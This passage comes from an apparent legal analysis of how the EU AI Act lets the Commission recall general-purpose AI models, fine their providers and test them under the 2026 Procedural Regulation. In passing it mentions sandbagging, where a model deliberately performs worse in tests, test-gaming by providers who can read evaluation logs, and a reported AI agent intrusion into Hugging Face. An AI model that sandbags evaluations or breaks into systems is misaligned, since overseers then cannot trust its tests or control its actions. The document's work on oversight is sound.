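It is less clear how far the provider would have to go. It can close accounts with EU addresses, but an American software company might still use the model in a product it sells in Europe. The Act defines making available as supply "for distribution or use on the Union market", so a withdrawal request could probably cover this indirect supply. The provider would then have to enforce the request through its contracts, including those with any cloud companies that resell access to the model.

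A shutdown also affects companies that have done nothing wrong. The firm in Ghent would lose the component its product depends on, and thousands of other companies might too. Article 93 gives them neither a notice period nor compensation. The Commission could give them time to switch models, or restrict the model instead of removing it. For example, it might ask the provider to stop supplying the model for assistants that read incoming email, while still allowing other uses.

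#### Models whose weights have left the provider

Some providers license their weights to business customers, who run the model on their own servers. A recall then resembles a car recall, because the provider knows its customers and can ask each of them to delete the model or install a corrected version. The provider can also end the licence if the contract allows it. It usually cannot check whether a customer has deleted every copy.

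When anyone can download a model's weights, nobody knows who has them. Downloaded copies run without any connection to the provider, so the provider cannot switch them off. Widely used open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 are also irrevocable, so a provider that used one cannot withdraw permission to use the model. The provider can remove the files from its own pages, ask the platforms that host copies to do the same, warn users and release a safer version. These steps would reduce new downloads, but anyone who has the files could upload them again.

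It is unsettled whether this would count as complying with a recall request. The definition of recall for AI systems covers any measure "aiming to achieve" the result, which would help the provider if the Court applied it to models. A provider that had taken every reasonable step could then say it had carried out the recall, even though copies remained in use. The Commission could avoid this argument by listing in its request the steps it expects. If it instead demanded the return of every copy, which is impossible, it would struggle to show that the provider's failure was intentional or negligent, as Article 101 requires for a fine.

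In 2026 the legislators took a similar view of a related problem in Recital 12 of the Digital Omnibus, which concerns AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. If users get round a system's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, but only ones that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source. The recital does not apply to Article 93, but a provider of an open-weight model would cite it.

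Article 93 also does not apply to people who hold copies of the model, unless they retrain it so heavily that they become providers themselves. National authorities can act against some AI systems that companies build with the copies, one product at a time. A recall of an open-weight model would therefore mostly slow its further spread. The Commission would have much more influence before most downloads happen, so the interim measures in the Procedural Regulation are especially relevant to such models.

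### Binding commitments

A provider may be able to avoid a formal request by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. Article 93(3) allows this only if the provider's model has systemic risk and the commitments are measures to mitigate a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission may then make the commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a formal finding of infringement.

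This arrangement can benefit both sides. The provider proposes its own solution, which probably suits its engineering better than one designed by officials. The Commission gets a binding result without first completing an evaluation, which it would have to do before requesting mitigation measures. However, the provider cannot insist on a dialogue, and the Commission need not accept its offer. The Commission also cannot use this procedure for disputes about copyright or documentation. A provider could still promise to correct its training summary, but the Commission could not make that promise binding under Article 93(3).

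It is unclear whether the Commission can fine a provider for breaking a binding commitment. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93", but a commitment is offered by the provider rather than requested. For AI systems, the Digital Omnibus lists breach of a binding commitment as a separate ground for a fine, whereas Article 101 has no equivalent.

Under the European Commission's Procedural Regulation, the Commission can reopen closed fining proceedings if the provider does not respect its commitments, if the Commission relied on incorrect information, or if the systemic risk changes significantly. The Commission could then fine the provider for the original infringement, if there was one. If the commitment dealt with a risk that involved no infringement, the Commission would have to persuade the Court that a commitment counts as a requested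 measure, or else evaluate the model and make a formal request.

### The provider's rights before a measure

Article 93 does not specify what a request must contain. Article 94 partly makes up for this by giving providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance rules. According to *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, inform the company without delay and tell it what remedies it has and the deadlines for using them. Before acting, the authority must also give the company at least 10 working days to be heard, unless the matter is too urgent. A provider would therefore normally have about two weeks to argue against a withdrawal.

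The 2019 rules refer to remedies under national law, which do not fit a measure by the Commission. The Act applies those rules "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary adaptations), so the Commission would presumably have to point the provider to the EU courts. Recital 169, on ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 169 Administrative fines* page, confirms that the Court of Justice can review all Commission decisions under the Act. A court case does not automatically suspend a measure, so a provider that wants to keep its model on the market during the case has to ask the court for a suspension.

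### What the Commission can fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four kinds of conduct for which the Commission may fine a provider:

- infringing "the relevant provisions" of the Act;
- failing to comply with an information request, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

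The Act does not list the "relevant" provisions, but they must include Articles 53 to 55, and probably the notification duty in Article 52. The Commission can therefore fine a provider for breaching Article 55, even though it may be unable to order compliance with that Article directly.

The Commission can fine a provider for obstruction even if the model turns out to be harmless. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, who describes refusing information, giving misleading answers and blocking an evaluation as each "finable on its own". Without this rule, a provider with something to hide might do better to refuse all cooperation, since the Commission has no power to search its premises for evidence about a model.

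Article 101 allows fines for refusing information requested under Article 91, but it does not clearly limit fines for incorrect or misleading information to such requests. The Commission could therefore argue that it can also fine a provider for a false statement in an informal structured dialogue. A provider would reply that every formal request under Article 91 must warn of fines, and that it received no such warning in the dialogue.

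#### Intent or negligence

The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". The Court of Justice explained what these words require in *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21), a December 2023 case under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Berlin data protection authority had fined a property company for keeping tenants' personal data longer than necessary. The Court held that a company acts intentionally or negligently if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew it was breaking the law. The authority did not have to show that the company's management had acted or known about the conduct.

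If the Court applies the same test to Article 101, a provider cannot excuse itself because an engineer forgot to pass on an incident report. It has a better defence where the duty is vague. Two competent companies might disagree about whether a particular way of testing a model reflects the state of the art, and one that chose carefully and recorded its reasons would not obviously be negligent. The Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines narrow this defence by making the duties somewhat more specific.

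#### How the Commission sets the amount

When setting a fine within the legal maximum, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Article 99, which governs fines for AI systems, lists many more factors, including the number of people affected, the damage they suffered, the company's cooperation and whether the company reported the infringement itself. The Commission can probably consider these factors under Article 101 as aspects of gravity or proportionality, but that article contains no explicit promise of a lower fine for a provider that reports its own breach.

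The Commission must also take into account any commitments the provider made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice. The Act sets no fixed discount, and its reference to commitments "made" leaves open how much a provider gains if it signed the Code and then ignored it. Rewarding a broken promise would make little sense, and the Commission could even treat one as evidence that the provider knew what it should have done. A signatory that generally followed the Code but failed on one point seems most likely to get credit.

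Article 101 also mentions a "periodic penalty payment", a sum that grows until the company complies, but it gives the Commission no power to impose one. The phrase may be left over from an earlier draft. The Digital Omnibus created a power to impose daily penalties, but it applies only to AI systems.

### The maximum fine

The maximum depends on the provider's worldwide turnover *T* in the preceding financial year:

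**Maximum fine = the higher of 0.03 × *T* and €15 million**

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, where 0.03 × *T* is €15 million. Below that turnover the maximum fine is €15 million, and above it the maximum is 3% of turnover. The small and mid-sized providers in the table are invented. The figure for Alphabet, Google's parent company, is based on Christoph's estimate that 3% of its turnover would exceed €9 billion.

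| Provider | Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million |
| At the crossover | €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| Mid-sized | €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| Alphabet | More than €300 billion | More than €9 billion | More than €9 billion |

The formula allows the largest fines, relative to turnover, for small companies. For the small provider in the table, the maximum of €15 million equals nine months' turnover. Article 99 caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the two amounts, which would be €0.6 million here, but this rule covers only "each fine referred to in this Article" and so does not apply to fines under Article 101. The proportionality requirement should keep an actual fine far below €15 million, but a start-up cannot tell this from the formula.

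Fast-growing companies face a different uncertainty, because Article 101 does not say which event the "preceding" year comes before. In competition cases, the Commission uses the last full business year before its decision. If it does the same here, a provider's maximum fine can rise during the investigation. A company whose turnover grew from €1 billion when it broke the rules to €5 billion in the year before the decision would face a maximum of €150 million instead of €30 million.

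#### A common error about refused information

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine, 3% of turnover or €15 million, for all four kinds of conduct. Some commentary incorrectly gives a lower maximum for obstruction. Christoph, for example, puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for providers that do not comply with information requests or that deny access for an evaluation.

The lower figures come from Article 99(5), which covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied to national authorities or to notified bodies, the organisations that certify certain AI systems. Since July 2026, these figures also apply to information that companies give the AI Office about the AI systems it supervises. A company can face different maximum fines for similar false answers to the same officials. If Alphabet misled the AI Office about a chatbot, the maximum would be 1% of turnover, or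 somewhat more than €3 billion, compared with three times that amount for misleading it about the underlying model.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) overstates the maximum fine for model providers as €35 million or 7% of turnover. Those figures come from Article 99(3), which covers banned practices.

#### Whose turnover counts

In a large technology group, the company that provides the model may earn only a small part of the group's turnover. Suppose that a subsidiary with a turnover of €300 million provides a model and belongs to a group with a turnover of €300 billion. The maximum fine is €15 million if only the subsidiary's turnover counts, and €9 billion if the whole group's turnover counts.

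Article 99's percentages apply when the offender is an "undertaking", which in EU competition law means an economic unit that can include a parent company and its subsidiaries. Article 101 instead refers to the turnover of "providers", and Article 3 defines a provider as a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body, not as an economic unit.

The Court has interpreted "undertaking" in two cases about fines under the GDPR. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, it held that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole economic unit, even if the authority fines only one company within it. It confirmed this in February 2025 in *ILVA* (C-383/23), a case about a Danish furniture chain that belonged to a larger group and had kept former customers' data for too long. The Court added that the authority must also consider the economic unit when it sets the actual fine, so that the fine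 is effective, proportionate and dissuasive given the group's resources.

A provider could argue that these rulings do not apply to Article 101. In both cases the Court relied on the word "undertaking" and on a GDPR recital that refers to competition law for the word's meaning. The legislators used that word in Article 99 but not in Article 101, and courts generally interpret penalties strictly. The legislators also did not change Article 101 when they had the opportunity in 2026. The Procedural Regulation does not define turnover either.

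The Commission could reasonably reply that Article 101 requires fines to be dissuasive, and that €15 million would hardly dissuade a group that earns €300 billion a year. Counting only the subsidiary's turnover would also encourage groups to place their models in small companies. *ILVA* offers some support for this reply, because the Court linked the group's economic capacity to the requirement that fines be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, which Article 101 also contains. But that part of the ruling concerns the size of a fine within the maximum, so it cannot by itself justify a higher maximum.

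In some cases, the Commission could avoid the problem by identifying the parent company as the provider. If the parent had the model developed and released it under its own name, it fits the definition in Article 3, whichever subsidiary runs the service. The dispute also matters much less for companies whose main business is AI, because most of their turnover comes from the models. For the large technology groups, the wording of Article 101 leaves a doubt that probably only the Court can resolve.

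### Review by the Court of Justice

Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply. The provider can challenge the fine in court. Article 101 gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so the Court can replace the Commission's assessment of the amount with its own. It may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

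This full review applies only to fines. If a provider challenges a request to withdraw its model, the court can annul the request if it was unlawful, but cannot replace it with a milder measure. After an annulment, the Commission would have to make a new request, and the model could return to the market in the meantime.

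## August 2025 to August 2026: duties in force before they could be enforced

The duties of model providers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to investigate, order measures and impose fines began a year later. A provider that ignored its duties during that year broke the law, but it remains disputed whether the Commission can now fine it for doing so.

### The calendar

Under Article 113, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but some parts took effect earlier. Chapter V, which contains the duties of model providers, took effect on 2 August 2025. So did the chapter on penalties, "with the exception of Article 101", which covers fines for model providers. Articles 88 to 94 are not among the early provisions, so the general date applies to them. Article 111(3) sets a separate deadline for models already on the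 EU market before 2 August 2025.

| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of newly released models; Commission decisions on which models have systemic risk |
| 16 August 2025 | Notification of models with systemic risk that providers had already trained, were training or were planning |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers under Articles 88 to 94 and fines under Article 101 |
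| 2 August 2027 | Compliance for older models |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI systems in areas such as recruitment and education (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI systems in regulated products such as lifts and toys (originally 2 August 2027) |

Articles 88 to 94 did not apply until August 2026. Before then, downstream providers had no formal right to complain about a model provider, and the scientific panel had no power to send qualified alerts.

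The Commission did have one binding power in the first year. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that it could take decisions under Article 52 from August 2025, because that Article belongs to Chapter V. It could designate a model as having systemic risk, or reject a provider's argument that its model had none. But if the provider ignored the resulting extra duties, the Commission could not enforce them.

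The last two rows of the table come from the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the dates for model providers (Wilson Sonsini). The high-risk rules were delayed because companies needed harmonised standards and other support that did not yet exist (Mayer Brown, 2026). Model providers had no harmonised standards either, but they had been able to use the Code of Practice since July 2025, so the case for giving them more time was weaker.

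### Four cases

#### A model released in March 2025

A provider that released a model in the EU in March 2025 must "take the necessary steps" to comply by 2 August 2027. Until then, it does not break the Act by having no training summary or copyright policy. Only the EU release date counts, so a model launched in the United States in March 2025 but not offered in the EU until September does not qualify for the later deadline.

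The Commission's guidelines also limit what the provider has to do by 2027. The provider need not retrain the model or make it unlearn data if its past actions cannot be undone, if some information about the training data no longer exists, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. It must use its copyright policy and training summary to disclose and justify any such gaps.

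It is less clear whether the Commission can use its powers over an older model before August 2027. A request to check compliance with duties that do not yet bind the provider would make little sense, but the Commission can test a model for systemic risk, and request safeguards, without alleging an infringement. Article 111(3) postpones the provider's obligations and does not mention the Commission's powers. If an older model proved unusually useful to hackers, the Commission could reasonably argue for acting at once. The provider could reply that giving access for a test is one of the "obligations laid down in this Regulation", and that it has until 2027 to meet all of them.

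#### A model released in October 2025

The provider of a model released in October 2025 needed the documentation, the copyright policy and the training summary from the day of release. If the model had systemic risks, the provider also had to assess and reduce them. If the provider was already training or planning such a model on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected a notification by 16 August. The Commission has been able to use all its powers over any model released that October since August 2026.

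The Code of Practice had appeared only about three weeks before the duties began, and the Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that providers might need time to adapt. It asked any provider that expected difficulties with a forthcoming model to tell the AI Office how and when it would comply. It also promised "particular consideration" for companies that had never released a model with systemic risk. This promise concerned the Commission's own conduct and did not change when the duties began.

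#### An older model updated in 2026

Suppose the provider in the first case updates its March 2025 model in May 2026, after months of further training that make it much better at writing software. Under the guidelines, the updated version still counts as the same model, and the provider still has until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission counts a model's life from the start of its "large pre-training run", the main training run that builds its general capabilities from a large amount of data. Anything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reads this as a rule without exceptions, so the original provider never creates a new model by developing the existing one further. The provider would lose the extra time only by starting again with a new pre-training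 run. Selling an update under a new name or version number makes no difference.

The Act's wording partly supports this reading. Article 111(2) similarly exempts older high-risk AI systems, but only until their design changes significantly. Article 111(3) has no such condition, which suggests that the legislators did not want one for models. However, recital 97 says that models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models", without distinguishing between changes by the original provider and changes by other companies. The guidelines also cite the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a product can count as new after an overhaul meant to change its performance, but they apply that idea only to changes by other companies.

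Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, so a provider that relies on the guidelines runs a small risk that the Court will disagree with them. The Commission could hardly call that provider negligent, though, for following the Commission's own interpretation. The rule also gives providers a reason to keep building on old pre-training runs. Until August 2027, a company could release much stronger versions of a March 2025 model without publishing a training summary for any of them.

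#### A company that modifies someone else's model

A company that modifies another provider's model becomes a provider itself only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the guidelines compare the computation used for the modification with the computation used to train the original:

**Modification compute > ⅓ × original training compute**

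Suppose another provider trained a model with 3 × 10^24 operations and released it in March 2025. The threshold for modifying it is then 10^24 operations. If a company in Lyon retrains the model with 1.2 × 10^24 operations and releases the result in May 2026, the company becomes the provider of a new model and has to comply from the day of release. If the original provider had done the same retraining, it would have had until August 2027 to comply.

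If the company does not know how much computation the original provider used and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the general thresholds, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. The original in this example is below 10^25, so the lower figure applies, and it is 30 times lower than the true threshold. A modification with 10^23 operations would then make the company a provider, even though it adds only about 3% to the original training. Companies that plan a large modification therefore have good reason to ask for the original provider's figure or estimate it.

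A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the safety duties in Article 55. In 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold.

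The test is easy to apply but can miss dangerous changes, because a company can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model with very little computation. The guidelines call the one-third figure "indicative", so the Commission could still argue that such a change significantly alters the systemic risk. In its FAQ, the Commission is less careful, telling companies that they become providers "specifically when" they exceed one-third.

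It is also unclear who counts as the modifier when a company retrains a model through the provider's own programming interface and never holds the weights. According to a footnote in the guidelines, control over the weights may be an important factor. The original provider might then be the modifier, and the retrained version would remain the provider's existing model.

### Fines for conduct before August 2026

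Two hypothetical providers each release a model on 15 October 2025 without publishing a summary of the content used to train it. One publishes the summary on 15 June 2026 and the other on 15 November 2026. Both infringe Article 53, but the first corrects its breach seven weeks before the Commission gains the power to fine providers.

#### Breaches that ended before August 2026

One argument for fining the first provider is that the duty already bound it. The guidelines state explicitly that the duties applied in the first year despite the lack of enforcement. The Act had also set the maximum fine in 2024, so the provider knew how much it might eventually have to pay for an infringement. Article 101 allows fines for infringements and does not exclude those committed before enforcement began. The European Commission's Procedural Regulation, which gives the Commission five years to impose a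 fine, does not exclude them either.

The opposing argument relies on the rule against retroactive penalties. Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence. The article refers to criminal offences, but in *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P), a 2005 case about a cartel of pipe makers, the Court of Justice held that the Commission must respect the principle when it fines companies under competition law. Fines under the AI Act are similar enough that the Court would probably apply the principle to them too.

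Article 113 postponed both the powers to investigate and Article 101, which creates the fine. This makes it difficult for the Commission to argue that only its enforcement powers were missing in the first year, and so to rely on the principle that new rules of procedure can normally apply to earlier events. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) noted that most of the Act's other penalty provisions took effect in August 2025, while those for model providers were delayed. So on 15 June 2026, no applicable provision set a fine for a missing training summary.

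*Dansk Rørindustri* is of limited help to the Commission. The Court let the Commission apply a stricter method of calculating fines to earlier conduct because the companies could have foreseen the change. But the law already allowed a fine when the cartel was operating. The argument against a fine seems clearly stronger for a breach that ended before 2 August 2026. The five-year period does not change this, because it limits how long the Commission can wait and does not create a penalty for earlier conduct.

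#### Breaches that continued

The second provider is in a much weaker position because it still had no summary on 2 August 2026 and went on infringing Article 53 for another three and a half months while fines were available. The Commission can fine it for that period without applying Article 101 retroactively.

It is less clear whether the Commission can also count the nine and a half months before August 2026 when it assesses how long the breach lasted. In *Rohlena v. the Czech Republic* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state could punish a continuing offence as a whole under a law that came into force partway through, but the earlier acts in that case had already been punishable under the previous law. The missing summary was unlawful before August 2026 but not punishable by a fine, so the Commission would be safer counting only the later months. It could still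 use the earlier months as evidence that the provider knew about the problem and had plenty of time to correct it.

Many of the duties continue for as long as a model is available. A provider has to keep its documentation up to date, maintain its cybersecurity and, under the guidelines, assess systemic risks throughout the model's life. If a provider skipped safety tests in October 2025 and never made up for them, it was still in breach in August 2026. If it reported a serious incident in May 2026, two months late, its breach ended when it filed the report.

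*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that in July 2026, days before the Commission's powers took effect, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. If an investigation found that weak safeguards had contributed, the Commission would struggle to fine OpenAI for the state of those safeguards in July. It could examine whether they were adequate from 2 August onwards, and whether OpenAI still owed it an incident report then.

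#### What the Commission has said

The guidelines say that from 2 August 2026 the Commission will use fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". This covers the second provider but not the first. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ expressly rules out fining the first provider, and the FAQ says only that the Commission will enforce full compliance from August 2026. A provider that corrected its breach in time could still cite the guidelines in its defence, because the Court held in *Dansk Rørindustri* that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules on how it will act.

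Even if the Commission cannot fine a provider for its earlier conduct, it can ask about that conduct when the answer helps it assess current compliance. A provider that gives a false answer in September 2026 about its tests in October 2025 commits a new infringement, and the Commission can fine it for that.

### Supervision without compulsion

During the first year, the AI Office relied mainly on talks, in particular its technical compliance dialogues with providers of the most advanced models. The guidelines describe its approach as "collaborative, staged, and proportionate" and invite providers to cooperate informally while training their models. The Office also expected providers of models with systemic risk to report to it without being asked.

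Article 53(3), which took effect with the rest of Chapter V in August 2025, obliges providers to cooperate with the Commission as necessary. But the only immediate risk to a provider that stopped responding was a worse relationship with its future supervisor.

#### Signatories of the Code

The Commission promised signatories leniency for the first year. According to its general FAQ, the AI Office would treat signatories that did not immediately carry out all their commitments as acting in good faith, and would not consider them to have broken the Code. The Commission gave up little by promising this, since it could not have fined anyone at the time. But the promise spared signatories the embarrassment of a public accusation, and it may have persuaded some companies to sign before they were ready to comply in full.

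The benefits that continue after August 2026 are more valuable. The Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, which gives them a fairly clear idea of what officials will check. The Commission also promises to place more trust in signatories, and it may reduce a fine because of commitments they have carried out.

According to Soares, the signatories in July 2026 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. X had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under the guidelines, a company that leaves out a chapter loses the benefits of signing for the duties in that chapter, so X must show by other means that it meets the documentation and copyright duties.

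#### Meta and other companies outside the Code

Meta had not signed any part of the Code. The Commission expects companies that have not signed to tell the AI Office how they comply and why their measures are sufficient. Its guidelines suggest a "gap analysis", which compares the company's own measures with those in the Code.

The extra requests these companies can expect may include requests for access to their models. The Commission says this is because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. That is plausible, because a signatory has already described its methods in a standard form, while Meta's could differ on every point. The prospect of extra requests also puts pressure on companies to sign a code that is legally voluntary. Christoph thinks visibly different treatment would give more of them a reason to sign.

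Until August 2026, this was only a warning, because the Commission could not yet send Meta a binding request. Meta could stay outside the Code for a year without facing the closer scrutiny. A company that objected to parts of the Code could sensibly wait to see how much extra work the Commission would demand.

#### The talks over Mythos

The Commission also had to negotiate with companies that had signed. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new Mythos model to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access for months before Anthropic agreed in June to share the model.

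The agreement can count as a success for informal supervision, since the EU obtained access before it had the power to demand it. But the delay was long for a model that its developer considered too dangerous for general release, and Anthropic could have refused access altogether. By June, Anthropic knew that in about two months the Commission would be able to fine providers for refusing access, but it is difficult to tell how much this influenced the company.

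From 2 August 2026, the Commission could order access to a model and fine a provider that refused. These powers would not necessarily have settled a dispute like the one over Mythos. A company that shares a model with only a few chosen organisations might argue that it has not yet placed the model on the EU market, and that the duties in Chapter V therefore do not apply.

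## July 2026: rules for testing models and deciding fines

The AI Act gives the Commission the power to test models and fine their providers, but leaves most of the procedure to later rules. The Commission adopted these rules, the Procedural Regulation, on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before its powers took effect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August, so the Commission had its powers for eight days without the detailed procedure. This made no practical difference, because the AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August.

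The regulation is an implementing act, in which the Commission works out the details of a law that the Parliament and the Council passed. A committee of member-state representatives gave an opinion on the text, but the Parliament had no vote. For this reason, an implementing act may not add powers to the law it implements. Whether the Commission respected that limit is disputed, mainly because the regulation lets it order interim measures.

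### The draft and the consultation

The Commission took comments on a draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, and BSA (2026), an industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, both wanted narrower access to models and stronger rights for providers. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) supported most of the draft on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, but asked for stricter rules on experts and for results to be published.

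The draft's wording differs from the final text on several points. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes much of the draft.

| Point | Draft of March 2026 | Final text of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on access to a model | None stated | Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
| Experts' declarations of interest | Not required | Required |
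| Provider's objections to an expert | No formal route | Provider may submit reasoned observations |
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | 21 days |
| Maximum length of the answer | 50 pages | 50 pages |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | By decision, with no stated time limit |
| Interim measures | Allowed before proceedings open | Allowed before proceedings open |

Most of the changes help providers. But the Commission kept nearly everything the industry groups disliked most, including access to model weights, the same level of access as employees, and the power to have logging switched off.

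### Access to the model

When the Commission wants to test a model, it adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, the components of the model and the deadline. It can also set a minimum speed and a minimum number of requests the model must handle. Without these minimums, a provider could grant access but run the model so slowly that the testers achieved little.

The regulation lists several kinds of access without defining them. Testers would probably use them roughly as follows.

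| Kind of access | What testers could do with it |
|---|---|
| Programming interface | Run automated tests on the model's answers |
| Source code | Check how filters and other safeguards work |
| Model weights | Study the model's internal calculations, or retrain it to see how easily its safeguards come off |
| Hosting infrastructure | Examine security, and check that customers get the same version as the testers |
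| System state | Inspect and change the data the model is working with during a conversation |
| Employees' access | Use internal tools and versions that customers never see |

Under the regulation, access "may include but is not limited to" employee-level access, so the Commission could in principle ask for access that no employee has.

The case for deep access is that a model's answers alone can mislead testers. Uuk cites a 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR reported that it lacked information it needed to interpret the results and that its tests were not robust to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Testers who can examine the model's internal calculations have a better chance of detecting sandbagging.

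BSA objected most strongly to sharing weights. Anyone who obtains them can run and retrain the model, and BSA cited a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND that catalogued 38 ways of attacking model weights. BSA also argued that the Code of Practice does not require signatories to give evaluators the weights, and that governments with weaker security might make the same demand. The security concern is serious, because a provider cannot recall stolen weights. However, the regulation does not require the provider to hand over a copy. The Commission sets the conditions of access in its decision, so it could have the experts work on the provider's secured machines, which is close to what BSA proposed.

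#### How much the Commission can ask for

AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, wanted the text to limit access to what is "necessary and proportionate". The Commission chose "appropriate", which is weaker because examining source code may be appropriate even when access through an interface would be enough. The difference may not matter much in court, because EU law requires proportionality anyway and Article 78 of the Act limits authorities to data they strictly need. The final text does not include CCIA Europe's request that the Commission treat model access as a last resort, or BSA's proposal for a compulsory dialogue before each request.

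A provider also has to remove "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Many providers limit how many questions a customer can ask per minute and automatically suspend accounts that ask about weapons or hacking. Both measures would obstruct a safety test. Contract terms that forbid customers from attacking the model could count as constraints too.

Uuk asked the Commission to state that it could test a model both with and without its safeguards. Testing with them shows the remaining risk, while testing without them shows what the model can do if someone bypasses them. The final text does not mention this, but the Commission could still demand both versions, because safeguards such as filters impede a test of the model's underlying abilities.

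The regulation's rules on access to infrastructure do not distinguish between the provider's machines and anyone else's. As BSA pointed out, many models run on other companies' cloud platforms, and thousands of organisations may host copies of an open-weight model. A provider that has no right to let officials into a cloud company's data centre could hardly be negligent for failing to do so. The Commission therefore probably could not fine the provider, and would have to rely on the cloud company to cooperate voluntarily.

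#### Switching off the logs

Providers normally keep logs of who uses a model and what they ask. The Commission may require a provider to switch off any logging that would capture the Commission's access, but only as far as this is needed to keep the evaluation reliable and confidential. Uuk supported this power because a provider that could read the test questions might adjust the model to pass the test.

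CCIA Europe replied that providers of models with systemic risk must by law protect those models, and that logs are part of that protection. Turning the logs off would make intrusion easier. BSA added that the provider would have no way to check that the experts used their access only for the evaluation.

The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) warned that without an audit trail, which inspectors usually keep, the Commission might struggle to prove what it did if a provider contests the results. The actuaries have an interest in reliable tests because insurers and pension funds build on these models.

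The draft would have let the Commission have logging measures disabled "and removed". The final text allows only disabling, which is a small concession. The Commission can keep its own records during the test, and would be unwise not to, but the regulation does not require it to. A log that the provider stores but cannot read until the evaluation ends would address most of the objections on both sides.

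### The independent experts

The Commission can find outside experts in three ways. It can publish a call for expressions of interest, with selection criteria, and build a standing list from the replies, so that it can later pick experts without a new procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire evaluators through public procurement. The standing list should save time in urgent cases because the Commission can vet people in advance.

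The regulation contains no criteria for technical competence. The Actuarial Association of Europe wanted experts with strong statistical skills, and the Future of Life Institute wanted experience in testing general-purpose models. The Commission can include such criteria in each call.

CCIA Europe opposed appointing panel members at all, because the panel also warns the AI Office about dangerous models. A member who voted for an alert might be reluctant to find that it was mistaken. But the Act allows these appointments, so an implementing regulation could not have ruled them out. The Commission could reduce the problem by choosing members who had no part in the alert.

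#### Independence

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, or has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider earlier evaluations that the expert carried out for the Commission. This may be a response to CCIA Europe's worry that one expert could test several competing models and carry secrets from one provider to the next.

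None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. Uuk compares the rules with those of two other EU bodies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority has its experts declare their interests over five years. Uuk also notes that evaluators can depend on an AI company in ways other than contracts, such as through research funding or free computing time.

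Stricter rules would make experts harder to recruit, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and many of them have worked for a provider. The Future of Life Institute therefore proposed a transition until August 2028, during which the Commission could recruit people directly from industry if they cut their current ties. After that, the Commission would have to exclude anyone who had a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months. The institute also wanted to bar experts from joining a provider for a year after their appointment, so that nobody would write a favourable report in the hope of a job. The final text includes neither the transition nor the bar.

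A provider that thinks an expert lacks independence or expertise can send the Commission reasoned observations. The Commission may end the expert's appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the provider right. It may also do so if new circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

#### Secrecy

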